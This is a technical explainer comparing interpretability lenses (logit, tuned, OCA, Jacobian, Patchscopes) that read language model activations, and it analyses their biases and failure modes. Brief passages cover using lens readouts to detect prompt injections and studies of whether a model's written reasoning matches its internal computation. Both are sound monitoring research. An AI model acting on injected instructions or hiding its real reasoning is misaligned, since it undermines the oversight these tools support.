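An outlier coordinate can distort the readout through normalization. Suppose an activation is (3, 1, 1, 1) and its first two coordinates give the logits of "8" and "6". Normalization divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries. The two logits then differ by about 1.15, so "8" gets 76% of the probability shared by these two tokens. If the fourth coordinate is 30 instead of 1, the difference shrinks to 0.13 and "8" gets 53%. Any token whose row puts positive weight on the fourth coordinate also rises. A user would see the confidence, or the whole list of top words, change abruptly between two neighboring layers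 on nearly every prompt. A change that also appears on unrelated texts isn't evidence of a step in the model's reasoning.

With the two outliers removed, the covariance still changes gradually with depth, and in many models it changes sharply at the final layer. Belrose and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents the same features differently at different layers. The unembedding matrix matches only the form they have at the end. (The tuned lens tries to correct for this with a trained map.)

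Drift is probably the hardest of these failures to notice, because it makes a concept seem to appear later than it does. Suppose the model stores "spider" at layer 12 along a direction 80 degrees away from the word's unembedding row, and by layer 20 the angle has fallen to 30 degrees. The concept's contribution to the word's score grows fivefold, even if the amount of "spider" in the activation stays the same. A plot of the word's rank would suggest that the model identified the animal around layer 20. The late appearance of "plasma" in GPT-2 could have the same explanation. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for people outside the field, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first, and that information the model relies on may never rank first.

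Many researchers now avoid the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers, where words spelled in Latin letters are legible in the examples. It treats the readouts as evidence of what is decodable rather than of what causes the output. Using only the late layers is reasonable as long as nobody claims that the Latin spellings first arise there, since they might be present earlier in a form that the lens can't decode.

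### The logit lens as a zeroth-order approximation

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, derive the lens from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value there plus correction terms built from its derivatives. A jet of order $k$ keeps the terms up to the $k$-th derivative. Let $\text{Dec}(x) = W_U\,\text{norm}(x)$ be the model's last step. Expanding it around the state at layer $\ell$ gives

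$$\text{Dec}(h_L) \approx \text{Dec}(h_\ell) + D\text{Dec}(h_\ell)\,(h_L - h_\ell) + \dots$$

where $D\text{Dec}$ is the matrix of first derivatives. Keeping only the first term leaves $\text{Dec}(h_\ell)$, the logits of the logit lens. The difference $h_L - h_\ell$ is the sum of all later updates, so the lens is accurate when these are small or when the logits respond little to them.

Chen and colleagues also tried higher orders. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, these gave more meaningful words than the logit lens, and the first-order logits were more similar to the model's own. But the first-order term contains $h_L$, the final state, so the lens uses the result of the layers it is supposed to skip. If normalization only divided by a fixed number, the first-order lens would reproduce the model's output exactly at every layer, even at one whose activation contained nothing relevant.

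Their similarity measure, the cosine between the two lists of logits, is also lenient because it is close to 1 whenever the logits share a large offset. For example, (105, 103, 102) and (102, 103, 105) rank three tokens in opposite orders but have a cosine of 0.9997. The derivation is useful because it shows exactly what the logit lens drops, but these results don't show that adding the dropped terms makes a readout more faithful to what the model is doing at layer $\ell$.

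### Checking the lens against Patchscopes

Another way to test a readout is to compare it with a different method. In the framework introduced by *Patchscopes* (2024), researchers insert an activation from one run of a model into a second run, where the prompt gets the model to put the activation's content into words. The second run can use many layers to decode the activation, whereas the logit lens uses only the model's final step.

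In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the logit lens to estimate when a model has settled on an answer, and compare this with when its written reasoning states it. At the end of each reasoning step, they check whether the lens gives the correct answer's token a probability above 30%. To validate the lens, they ran Patchscopes on 8,864 steps from three models and seven sets of problems. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at mid-depth and 74.7% at the final layers. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found the answer; the lens alone found it on 0.0% of steps at mid-depth and 1.5% at the final layers. They conclude that the lens is conservative, meaning that it misses some answers but rarely gives false positives.

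The mid-depth figures are weaker support for this than they look. If Patchscopes found the answer on 24.4% of steps, a lens that never showed the answer would still agree with it on the other 75.6% and would never find an answer alone. To distinguish a lens that sometimes shows the answer from one that never does, we would need to know how often both methods found it.

At the final layers, the lens matches the token the model outputs more than 99% of the time, so its disagreement with Patchscopes can't be mainly a decoding error by the lens. If Patchscopes still finds the answer on about a quarter of steps where the lens doesn't, it must be detecting something other than the next token. The model may have computed the answer without being about to output it, or Patchscopes' second run may have computed it from the activation.

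Patchscopes may produce correct answers that the activation doesn't contain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested it on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 38% accuracy over six kinds of question. Given only the original text and the question, without the activation, the same model scored 64%. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the activation contained the answer, because it might contain only the question. In further experiments, the decoding model often answered from its own knowledge when it knew facts that the original model didn't. Some of the 24% that the logit lens "missed" may never have been in the activation.

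The logit lens and Patchscopes are also not independent. Both start from the same activation, and the logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes in which the researcher inserts the activation at the very end of the model, so that only normalization and unembedding remain. If both methods produce the same word, that word is less likely to be an artifact of one way of decoding, but the agreement can't show that the model uses the word.

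Li, Yang and colleagues therefore also intervened on the activations. They subtracted the activation's component along the answer token's unembedding direction, multiplied by 1, 3, 5 or 10, and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on planning problems, where intervening at 86% of its depth switched 11 of 20 answers between right and wrong. On difficult science questions, at most 10% of answers switched in any model tested. A factor of 1 removes the component, but a factor of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. At that strength, one of the model's outputs became endlessly repeated fragments of the answer word. Some answers may therefore have switched because of general damage, and changing the activation by the same amount in a random direction would show how many.

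## Training a map from each layer to the final prediction

The logit lens sets the updates from all later layers to zero and reads every layer in the coordinates of the last one. The tuned lens corrects for both with a map fitted to data for each layer. Its readouts predict the model's output much better, but a readout that predicts the output well can fail to show the intermediate step computed at that layer.

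### A constant and a matrix for each layer

The sum of the later layers' missing updates may be far from zero when averaged over many texts, so Belrose and colleagues begin by adding a constant vector $b_\ell$ to the activation before unembedding it. In the earlier example, the later layers subtract 4 from the second coordinate on every text. Adding the constant (0, −4) turns the state (3, 5) into (3, 1), and "8" now correctly ranks above "the".

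A constant doesn't help if the layer stores information along different directions from the final layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore also multiply the activation by a matrix $A_\ell$:

$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Suppose a layer stores evidence for "8" in a third coordinate, which the unembedding doesn't use. A matrix that copies the third coordinate into the first makes this evidence readable. The matrix and an added constant form an affine map, called a translator. Training starts with the identity matrix, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens.

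The unembedding matrix stays fixed, which keeps the translators small. In GPT-2 small, one translator has about 590,000 parameters, while an unembedding matrix has 38.6 million. Belrose and colleagues also tried training a separate unembedding for each layer, but these needed more data and often predicted worse. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

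A translator trained for one layer usually works on neighboring layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. The loss is smaller when the two layers have more similar covariance matrices (a rank correlation of −0.78 in Pythia 12B). This fits the idea that representations change gradually with depth. Translators also keep working after the model is fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues trained a set on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On chat transcripts, it did as well as a set trained on Vicuna itself.

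### The model's own output as the target

Training changes only the translators and leaves the model's weights fixed. The training loss is the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$ to the readout $q_\ell$, which is also the usual measure of readout agreement.

One could instead train the translators to predict the token that actually comes next in the text. But suppose a weak model always answers the spider question with "6", although its middle layers represent the spider. A translator trained on texts with the right answer can itself learn to associate "spider" with "8", and the readout would then show a correct answer that the model never computes. Belrose and colleagues chose the model's own output as the target because learning this association would then increase the loss.

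Training a translator to match the final prediction doesn't prevent it from computing things that the model works out only in later layers. For example, the translator can turn "spider" into "8" at a layer where the model hasn't yet retrieved the number.

The tuned lens predicts the model's output clearly better than the logit lens does. Belrose and colleagues found that it had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, across the model families they tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on which the logit lens does poorly. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was also much less biased toward particular tokens. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares how often each lens's top token is the true next token in a 12-layer model. After the ninth layer, the logit lens is right 22.7% of the time and the tuned lens 29.7%. After the last layer, both are right 39.0% of the time.

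### Extracting a causal basis

To test whether the lens relies on the same features as the model, Belrose and colleagues first need to find the features the lens relies on. Their method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction whose erasure changes the lens's readouts the most, as measured by the influence $\sigma$ defined earlier. It then searches for the next most influential direction among those perpendicular to the first, and so on:

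$$v_i = \arg\max_{\|v\| = 1}\; \sigma(v; \text{lens}) \quad \text{with } v \perp v_1, \dots, v_{i-1}$$

The search uses a batch of 131,072 tokens and starts from the directions that the translator stretches most, which speeds it up. Ideally, it would find directions in descending order of influence, but it sometimes gets stuck, so the directions are sorted at the end.

They then measured each direction's influence on the model itself. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the Spearman correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rank the directions in the same order. They found no direction that had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. This is good evidence that the lens at this layer doesn't depend on features that the model doesn't use.

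This result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Mean ablation changes activations more along directions in which they vary widely, so those directions would tend to rank high for both the lens and the model even if the two used them differently. Layer 18 is also three-quarters of the way through the model, where the logit lens tends to work reasonably well too, and there is no logit lens figure to compare with the 0.89. The directions also need not correspond to concepts. If the lens relies on "spider" and "insect" directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the search finds "spider" first, the search can then recover only the part of "insect" that is perpendicular to "spider".

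For the second test, Belrose and colleagues resampled the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and measured the Aitchison similarity between the resulting changes in the lens's prediction and the model's output. The similarity rose with depth for both lenses and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. The gain is modest considering how much better the tuned lens predicts the output. Each lens was also tested on its own ten directions, so the results don't compare the two lenses on the same interventions.

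They also used the lenses to choose which neurons to switch off. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. They projected these vectors onto the vocabulary, had a classifier score each vector's top 30 words for toxicity, and switched off the 20 neurons whose words scored as most toxic. In OPT-125M, the share of toxic outputs fell from 50% to 43% with the logit lens and to 39% with the tuned lens, with almost no increase in perplexity. But in four other small models, toxicity didn't fall significantly. So toxic words in a neuron's projection aren't a reliable sign that switching it off will make the model less toxic.

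### Keeping the later MLP blocks

Li and Janson propose a different method, the Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens. At the last token position, it replaces the output of each later attention layer with a constant vector and runs the later MLP blocks as usual. They choose all the constants together so that the resulting prediction is as close as possible to the model's own.

No information can then arrive from earlier tokens after layer $\ell$. On the spider prompt, the remaining MLP blocks may be able to retrieve "8" if the activation at "is" already encodes the spider and the request for a number of legs. They can't if the spider is still encoded only at "webs", because attention can no longer move that information to "is". The OCA lens tests whether the activation at one position holds enough context for the model's own MLP blocks to produce the answer.

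The OCA lens also has far fewer parameters to fit than the tuned lens. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, a tuned lens translator has about 2.6 million parameters, while an OCA lens at any layer has at most about 77,000. The OCA lens still predicts better, with a loss in GPT-2 XL that falls below 0.01 around layer 35. The tuned lens doesn't reach that level even at the last layer.

Li and Janson then compared the two lenses on magnitude correlation and Aitchison similarity. The OCA lens scored better on both measures at every layer and with all five kinds of intervention they tried, from adding noise in random directions to resampling the hundred most important ones. They approximated the causal basis with a singular value decomposition because they found the original causal basis extraction computationally demanding and unstable.

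The tuned lens probably scores lower because a translator can exploit correlations. Li and Janson give the example of a direction that predicts what later attention will bring in. Suppose the word "webs" in the prompt leaves a trace at "is" that later layers don't use, because they get the spider from the earlier position. A translator can use the trace to predict "8". Erasing the trace then changes the tuned lens's readout but not the model's output. Constants can't pick up such a correlation on their own, so the OCA lens can use the trace only if the model's own MLP blocks respond to it.

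However, part of the OCA lens's advantage is less informative because the lens shares its MLP blocks with the model, so we should expect the two to respond similarly when an activation changes. The comparison also doesn't show that the lens's readouts name intermediate steps. Running the MLP blocks gives "spider" more opportunity to become "8" before the readout. And because the OCA lens isn't linear, it has no single direction for each token, so Li and Janson had to fit a linear map to it before they could find a basis.

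The OCA lens can be very useful for extracting answers. Li and Janson asked GPT-2 XL to sort Wikipedia articles by topic, with correct examples in the prompt. The OCA lens's best layer was 18.0 percentage points more accurate than the model's own output, while the tuned lens's best layer was 2.9 points more accurate. When the examples were wrong, the gains were 28.8 and 19.2 points, respectively.

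### Skipping to the answer

A lens can score well on the causal tests even if its readout never includes the concept the model is using. Suppose a translator maps "spider" onto "8". Erasing the "spider" direction then lowers "8" in both the readout and the model's output. The lens passes because the direction has a large influence on both and changes them in the same way, but someone reading the word list sees only "8".

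Gurnee and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. One of their prompts requires the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gives meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onward.

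On other prompts, the tuned lens skips to a less impressive token, such as the next letter in a fluorescent protein's amino acid sequence or whitespace in a poem. Intermediate words such as "Mars" appear in some layers, but at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how often each lens recovers a known intermediate concept. The tuned lens came last overall across the six sets of prompts and recovered almost nothing on two of them. At the positions they read in those prompts, the next token is a period or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token well reveals little about the intermediate concept.

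The training loss rewards this behavior. For a given activation $h$, the readout with the lowest possible loss is

$$q^*(h) = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid h\,]$$

which is the average of the model's final distributions over all texts that produce this activation. An affine map can only approximate $q^*$, but training pushes it in that direction. Nothing in the formula refers to what the model has computed by layer $\ell$. If the activation shows only that a color will follow, the best readout is a distribution over color words, perhaps with "red" on top. If "Mars" is also present, the best readout gives "red" even more probability.

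"Mars" itself gets almost no probability, because the model won't output it at this position. A lens that gave "Mars" 50% and halved the probabilities of all other tokens would increase its loss by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Training therefore penalizes the readout that a researcher looking for the intermediate step would want.

The translator may have produced "red" at layer 38 from a representation of Mars, or it may have detected that the answer should be a color and returned the most likely one. Gurnee and colleagues favor the second explanation. One could test this by changing the planet in the question so that the answer is "blue". If the lens still shows "red" at layer 38, it was using the type of the answer rather than the planet.

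Before anyone measured the effect, researchers had objected that training a map to the final prediction could erase the intermediate signals they wanted to study. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models prompts such as a request for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". They chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English so they could compare the probabilities directly. Under the logit lens, neither word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Then English "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. They avoided the tuned lens because its training would map the English-like state to the Chinese output and, in their words, "optimize away" the signal. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a chess-playing network, rejects the tuned lens for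 a similar reason. It looks for "forgotten" puzzles, in which an earlier layer disagrees with the final output, and the tuned lens's training objective penalizes that disagreement.

Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" to read out words that consist of several tokens. For each word, they averaged the activations from passages in which the word comes next, then derived a direction that separates these passages from the others. Like the tuned lens, the template lens learns which activations precede a word, and it also sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. This suggests that the problem comes from fitting a map to the output rather than from a detail of the tuned lens's translators.

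Whether skipping is a fault depends on what the lens is for. The developers' documentation, *Tuned Lens*, describes the readout as "the best prediction that can be made" from an intermediate state. This accurately describes the training objective, and such a prediction is enough for some purposes. Belrose and colleagues used the lens to try to detect prompt injections, inserted instructions that make a model ignore its task. They recorded how Pythia 12B's answer probabilities changed from layer to layer on normal prompts, then flagged prompts with unusual patterns. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the better of their two detectors separated injected from normal prompts perfectly with the tuned lens and scored 0.89 out of 1 with the logit lens. A baseline that used the activations directly was also perfect, so this task didn't require converting them into word predictions.

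The problem is more serious for multi-step reasoning. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) examines whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal steps. Among other methods, it uses the tuned lens to look for the bridge entity, which links the two steps of a question. It reads the lens at the last token of the question's subject, both in the question and in the first written reasoning step, and combines the results from all layers. If the lens skips ahead to the final prediction, it can miss an entity that the model uses. The opposite error is also possible in the written step. If the bridge entity comes right after the subject, the tuned lens may show it only because the model is about to write it, so a match between the internal and written entities would be expected.

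### When the lens disagrees with the output

The objection can be overstated, because a lens trained to reproduce the output doesn't always do so. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models classification tasks with wrong examples in the prompt. Under the tuned lens, accuracy peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance at the final layer, so the lens was showing answers that the model did not go on to give.

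*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests Gemma 4 E4B on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose true next-symbol probabilities can be calculated. In the early to middle layers, the tuned lens's readouts were closer to the true probabilities than the model's output. The lens had never been given the true probabilities, so the paper concludes that the model has a nearly optimal prediction at these layers and that later computation makes it slightly worse. A separate probe for the state of the process also worked best at early to middle layers, which supports this conclusion. The lens result alone would be weaker evidence, because a simple map fitted to the model's outputs can average out some of their errors and so may be closer to the true probabilities than the outputs are.

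Both results make sense if the tuned lens shows the output that usually follows from a given activation. On ordinary text, this is close to the model's actual output, but the two differ when later layers do something unusual, such as copying the pattern of wrong examples. Disagreement between a tuned readout and the output is therefore informative, while agreement at an early layer is little evidence of what the model has already computed.

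### The bias term in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues found a different problem in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The tuned lens and logit lens directions for the same token have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 there, yet the two lenses hardly ever agree on the top word. The difference comes almost entirely from the bias term $b_\ell$. Removing it reduces the KL divergence between the two readouts to nearly zero, so $A_\ell$ has almost no effect in these layers. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens's better predictions come from the bias term alone and that the lens does not use the input.

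A constant can greatly reduce the loss without any information about the text. Suppose the model gives "the" and "8" 50% each on one text, and "the" and "6" 50% each on another. A readout that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.1 nats. A constant readout with 50% on "the" and 25% on each number would have a loss of 0.35 nats, and it would rank "the" first on both texts.

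The tuned lens adds its constant bias to an activation that still varies with the input, so "ignoring the input" is a little too strong as a general description. *Darkness Visible* reports that the tuned lens is right 3.5% of the time when applied to the embedding, before any layer has run, which is about as accurate as always answering with a single very common token. After the fourth layer it is right 11.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the logit lens. No constant answer could do that well on ordinary English, so the readout must depend on the text. However, this is a different and much smaller model, and in any model the bias part of the correction is the same for every text.

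The bias term matters for how we interpret common words in early readouts. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applies the tuned lens to Pythia 6.9B and finds that after the first layer, more than 75% of the top tokens are among the ten most frequent in the language, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. The study takes this as evidence that the model starts with a statistical guess and then refines it. But a lens that can extract little from an early layer would also show common words because of its bias term, whether or not the model has made any guess.

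The study tests in two ways whether common words appear in the early layers only because they dominate the loss. First, it shows that the average probability of each token under the lens matches the model's average. This can't settle the question, because a constant readout can match those averages perfectly. For the second, stronger test, the study retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still a very frequent top token in the early layers. This makes that explanation unlikely, but it doesn't show that later layers use the common words as a guess. Testing that would require changing the activation.

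A bias term can also make meaningless vectors look coherent. Belrose and colleagues projected the vectors written by MLP neurons in Pythia 125M onto the vocabulary and scored how similar the top words were to one another. The average score rose from 0.080 with the logit lens to 0.163 with the tuned lens. It rose about as much, from 0.069 to 0.153, when they randomly shuffled the entries of the weight matrix. A constant bias that pulls every readout toward the same group of words would have this effect, although they didn't test that explanation.

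*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* includes one intervention that checks the tuned lens's timing. On multiple-choice questions, the lens shows the valid options rising to the top of the predictions first, and a choice between them only in later layers. To test whether the model has these two phases, the study took activations from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted them into a run on a question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the activations were inserted at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were inserted at a later one. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, this change occurred at about the layer where the lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B the two layers didn't match, apparently because near misses such as "neutral" or a lowercase letter stayed among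 the top tokens for longer.

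## Measuring a layer's average effect on later output

The tuned lens skips ahead to the model's final output because it is trained to use anything in an activation that predicts that output, whether or not later layers use it. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is based on causal effects instead. For each layer, it estimates how a small change to the residual stream would change the final residual stream, averages this over many texts, and uses the average as its map.

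### Computing the lens by backpropagation

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. Changing it can alter the final residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. For very small changes this effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final vector changes with coordinate $j$ of the activation. The lens averages these matrices over source positions, over current and later target positions, and over prompts:

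$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{t}\;\sum_{t' \geq t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

where $N$ is the number of terms in the sum.

To read an activation, one replaces all the later layers with this matrix and then applies the model's usual last step:

$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, so the logit lens assumes that a change at layer $\ell$ reaches the end of the model unaltered. The lens vector for a token is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. Suppose the unembedding row for "spider" is (1, 0), and the later layers on average add the second coordinate to the first, so the lens vector for "spider" is (1, 1). For the activation (1, 3), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 and the Jacobian lens gives it 4 (ignoring normalization), because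 the Jacobian lens also counts evidence that later layers have yet to add to the first coordinate.

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, produces the matrix one row at a time. The program runs a prompt through the model, then starts a backward pass with a 1 on coordinate $i$ of the final residual stream at every position. At each source position, this gives the derivative of coordinate $i$ summed over that position and all later ones. Averaging over source positions and prompts gives row $i$. A single backward pass gives row $i$ of every layer's matrix, because it goes through all the layers.

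Each prompt therefore takes one backward pass for each coordinate of the residual stream, which means 768 passes for GPT-2 small and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. That many prompts would take 768,000 passes for GPT-2 small and about 4.1 million for Llama-3.1-8B, though many can run in parallel. Once the matrices are computed, a readout needs only one more matrix multiplication than the logit lens.

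The formula averages over target positions, but the program sums over them. A 128-token sequence has 8,256 pairs of a source position and a target position at or after it, so the program's matrix is 64.5 times as large as the average over pairs. Normalization removes this factor from the readout, and the factor also cancels in a coordinate swap. But anyone who adds a multiple of a lens vector to an activation has to account for the factor when choosing the multiple.

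### What averaging keeps

On the spider prompt, slightly increasing "spider" in the activation should raise the logit of "8", because the question is about legs. In a text about what spiders eat, it might raise the logit of "flies", and in a text about to name the animal, the logit of "spider". The Jacobian from a single prompt therefore mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how it uses the concept in that context.

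Averaging over many texts separates effects that recur across texts from effects specific to one text. Suppose that, in each of ten texts, strengthening the representation of "spider" raises the logit of "spider" by 1 and the logit of some other word by 3, with a different other word each time. In any single text, the other word looks more important. Averaged over all ten texts, the increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.3 for each of the other words.

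Effects in opposite directions cancel completely. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, write the size of the averaged response to a direction $v$ of length 1 as a product:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response to a small change along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction that remains after averaging over target positions within a text, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is the fraction that remains after averaging over texts. Suppose a change along $v$ moves the output by +3 on half of all texts and by −3 on the other half. Then $a$ is 3 but $\rho_c$ is 0, so the lens gives no weight to a direction that affects the output on every text. A concept's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

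To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers to predict sequences generated by several hidden states. In one experiment, an extra symbol sometimes reversed the meaning of the next observation, and they varied how often this happened for each state. The lens ranked the states in the order the theory predicts, with the most consistently processed state first. The results were noisier than when they varied the other two factors. In four open language models, the directions that the averaged Jacobian amplifies most were more coherent on new text than random directions.

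An average of Jacobians may not resemble any of the matrices being averaged. For example, 90-degree rotations to the left and to the right both preserve the length of every vector, but their average is the zero matrix. In the four language models, the singular values of the average Jacobian, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, also differ from those of the Jacobians for individual prompts. $J_\ell$ is therefore the part of the later layers' response that stays the same from prompt to prompt, not their response to a typical prompt.

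### Derivatives and regression slopes

A small example shows how a derivative differs from a fitted map. Suppose the model computes $y = a + c$, where $a$ is a number in the activation being read and $c$ is a number at another token position, which attention brings in later. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A regression that predicts $y$ from $a$ alone has the slope

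$$\frac{\text{Cov}(y, a)}{\text{Var}(a)} = \frac{\text{Var}(a) + \text{Cov}(c, a)}{\text{Var}(a)} = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9$$

The derivative of $y$ with respect to $a$ is 1, because it holds $c$ fixed. If a researcher raises $a$ by 1 and changes nothing else, $y$ rises by 1, so the regression overstates the effect by 90%. But when nobody intervenes, the regression predicts $y$ much better than a slope of 1 does, with a mean squared error of 0.19 rather than 1.

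Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, and more data doesn't remove it. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that if an outcome depends on $f_X(X) + f_Z(Z)$, the best predictor from $X$ alone is $f_X(X) + \mathbb{E}[f_Z(Z) \mid X]$, apart from a constant. In the example, the second term is $0.9a$. If the model ignored $a$ and computed $y = c$, the regression would still have a slope of 0.9, while the derivative would be 0. The same thing can happen when a tuned lens exploits a trace of "webs" that the model doesn't use.

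The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, makes a related argument about later computation. If a model is thinking about basketball at some layer, regression gives the best guess of what it will be thinking about at the last layer, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian shows what the model would be more likely to say if it thought about basketball very slightly more. Nanda argues that such a small change can't trigger the further processing that thinking strongly about basketball would, so the lens shows only what is already present at that layer.

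Measuring only small changes doesn't by itself remove the step from "spider" to "8". Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0, s - 2)$, where $s$ is the amount of "spider" in the activation, and adds the result to the logit of "8". When $s$ is 3, the neuron is already active and even a tiny increase in $s$ raises that logit, but when $s$ is 0, a tiny increase has no effect. If $s$ exceeds 2 at one position in a thousand, the neuron contributes only 0.001 to the average derivative of the logit with respect to $s$. The step is therefore nearly absent from the average largely because few of the texts are about spiders. A lens fitted only to questions about spiders' legs would presumably show more of "8".

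### When the two coincide

For some distributions, averaging derivatives gives the same answer as regression. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, derive this for the Jacobian lens from Stein's lemma. In one dimension, let $h$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and density $p$. The slope of the density is then $p'(h) = -\frac{h - \mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(h)$. For a smooth function $f$ that doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts gives

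$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h - \mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\text{Cov}(f(h), h)}{\text{Var}(h)}$$

which is the regression slope. For example, if $f(h) = h^3$ and $h$ has mean 0 and variance 1, both sides equal 3. The same holds for vectors, with the average Jacobian on the left and the matrix of regression slopes on the right.

The derivation assumes that the output depends on only one activation. A real output also depends on activations at other positions, as $y$ depends on both $a$ and $c$ in $y = a + c$. In that example, the two slopes are still 1 and 1.9 even when $a$ and $c$ are Gaussian and the model is linear. So the Jacobian lens matches the best linear predictor only if the activations are Gaussian and the activation being read is uncorrelated with any omitted variable that affects the output.

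Activations aren't Gaussian either, and Ostrow and colleagues object to the derivation for this reason. In transformers, a few coordinates take values far larger than the rest. Suppose $h$ is always very close to either −1 or 1, equally often. Then $h^3$ is nearly equal to $h$, so its regression slope on $h$ is about 1, but its average derivative is still about 3, compared with 1 for $h$. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the average Jacobian, unlike a linear probe, also depends on how the network would respond in directions that real activations never take.

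Gurnee and colleagues use Stein's lemma to motivate the template lens, but acknowledge that both assumptions fail. Those failures may help explain why the template lens tends to skip to the answer more than the Jacobian lens does.

### Choices in fitting the lens

The formula's target is the final residual stream, but Gurnee and colleagues stop one block earlier by default. Including the last block sometimes added noise to the readouts, perhaps because that block specializes in calibrating the next-token prediction. At the target layer, $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so the lens reduces to the logit lens.

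Mistakes in these details are easy to overlook. According to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a page documenting lenses for an open model, reading a block's input instead of its output produces the neighboring layer's Jacobian. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, so the difference looks more like noise than a bug. The page also warns against using the last position of a sequence as a source, because its only target is itself and it therefore adds a nearly unchanged copy of the activation to the average.

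Changing an activation can change both what information attention moves and which positions it comes from. In one variant, Gurnee and colleagues block derivatives through the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention pattern, so the lens measures only what passes along the existing pattern. Freezing the pattern can increase the effect of ablating lens vectors, so the default version is not the strongest on every test.

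The lens normally includes an activation's effect on the current position and all later ones. In a sequence of 128 tokens, the source and target are the same position in only 1.6% of pairs. A version restricted to the current position is closer to the logit lens, while one restricted to later positions measures what the activation contributes to the rest of the text. Gurnee and colleagues found the variants fairly consistent overall. Nanda reads the same results differently, noting that the current-position version beats the logit lens only slightly on their tests, so most of the gain comes from including later tokens. This makes sense for a concept like "spider", which the model may represent without being about to output the word.

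Including every pair may also add noise. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total squared size. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbor, and others involve a few positions that affect much of the later text or respond to many earlier positions. Keeping only the top 20% of pairs raised their score for recovering intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. Using only same-position pairs gave 17.1 and leaving them out gave 15.0, so same-position and cross-position pairs both seem to contribute. These figures come from one model and lenses fitted on 200 examples.

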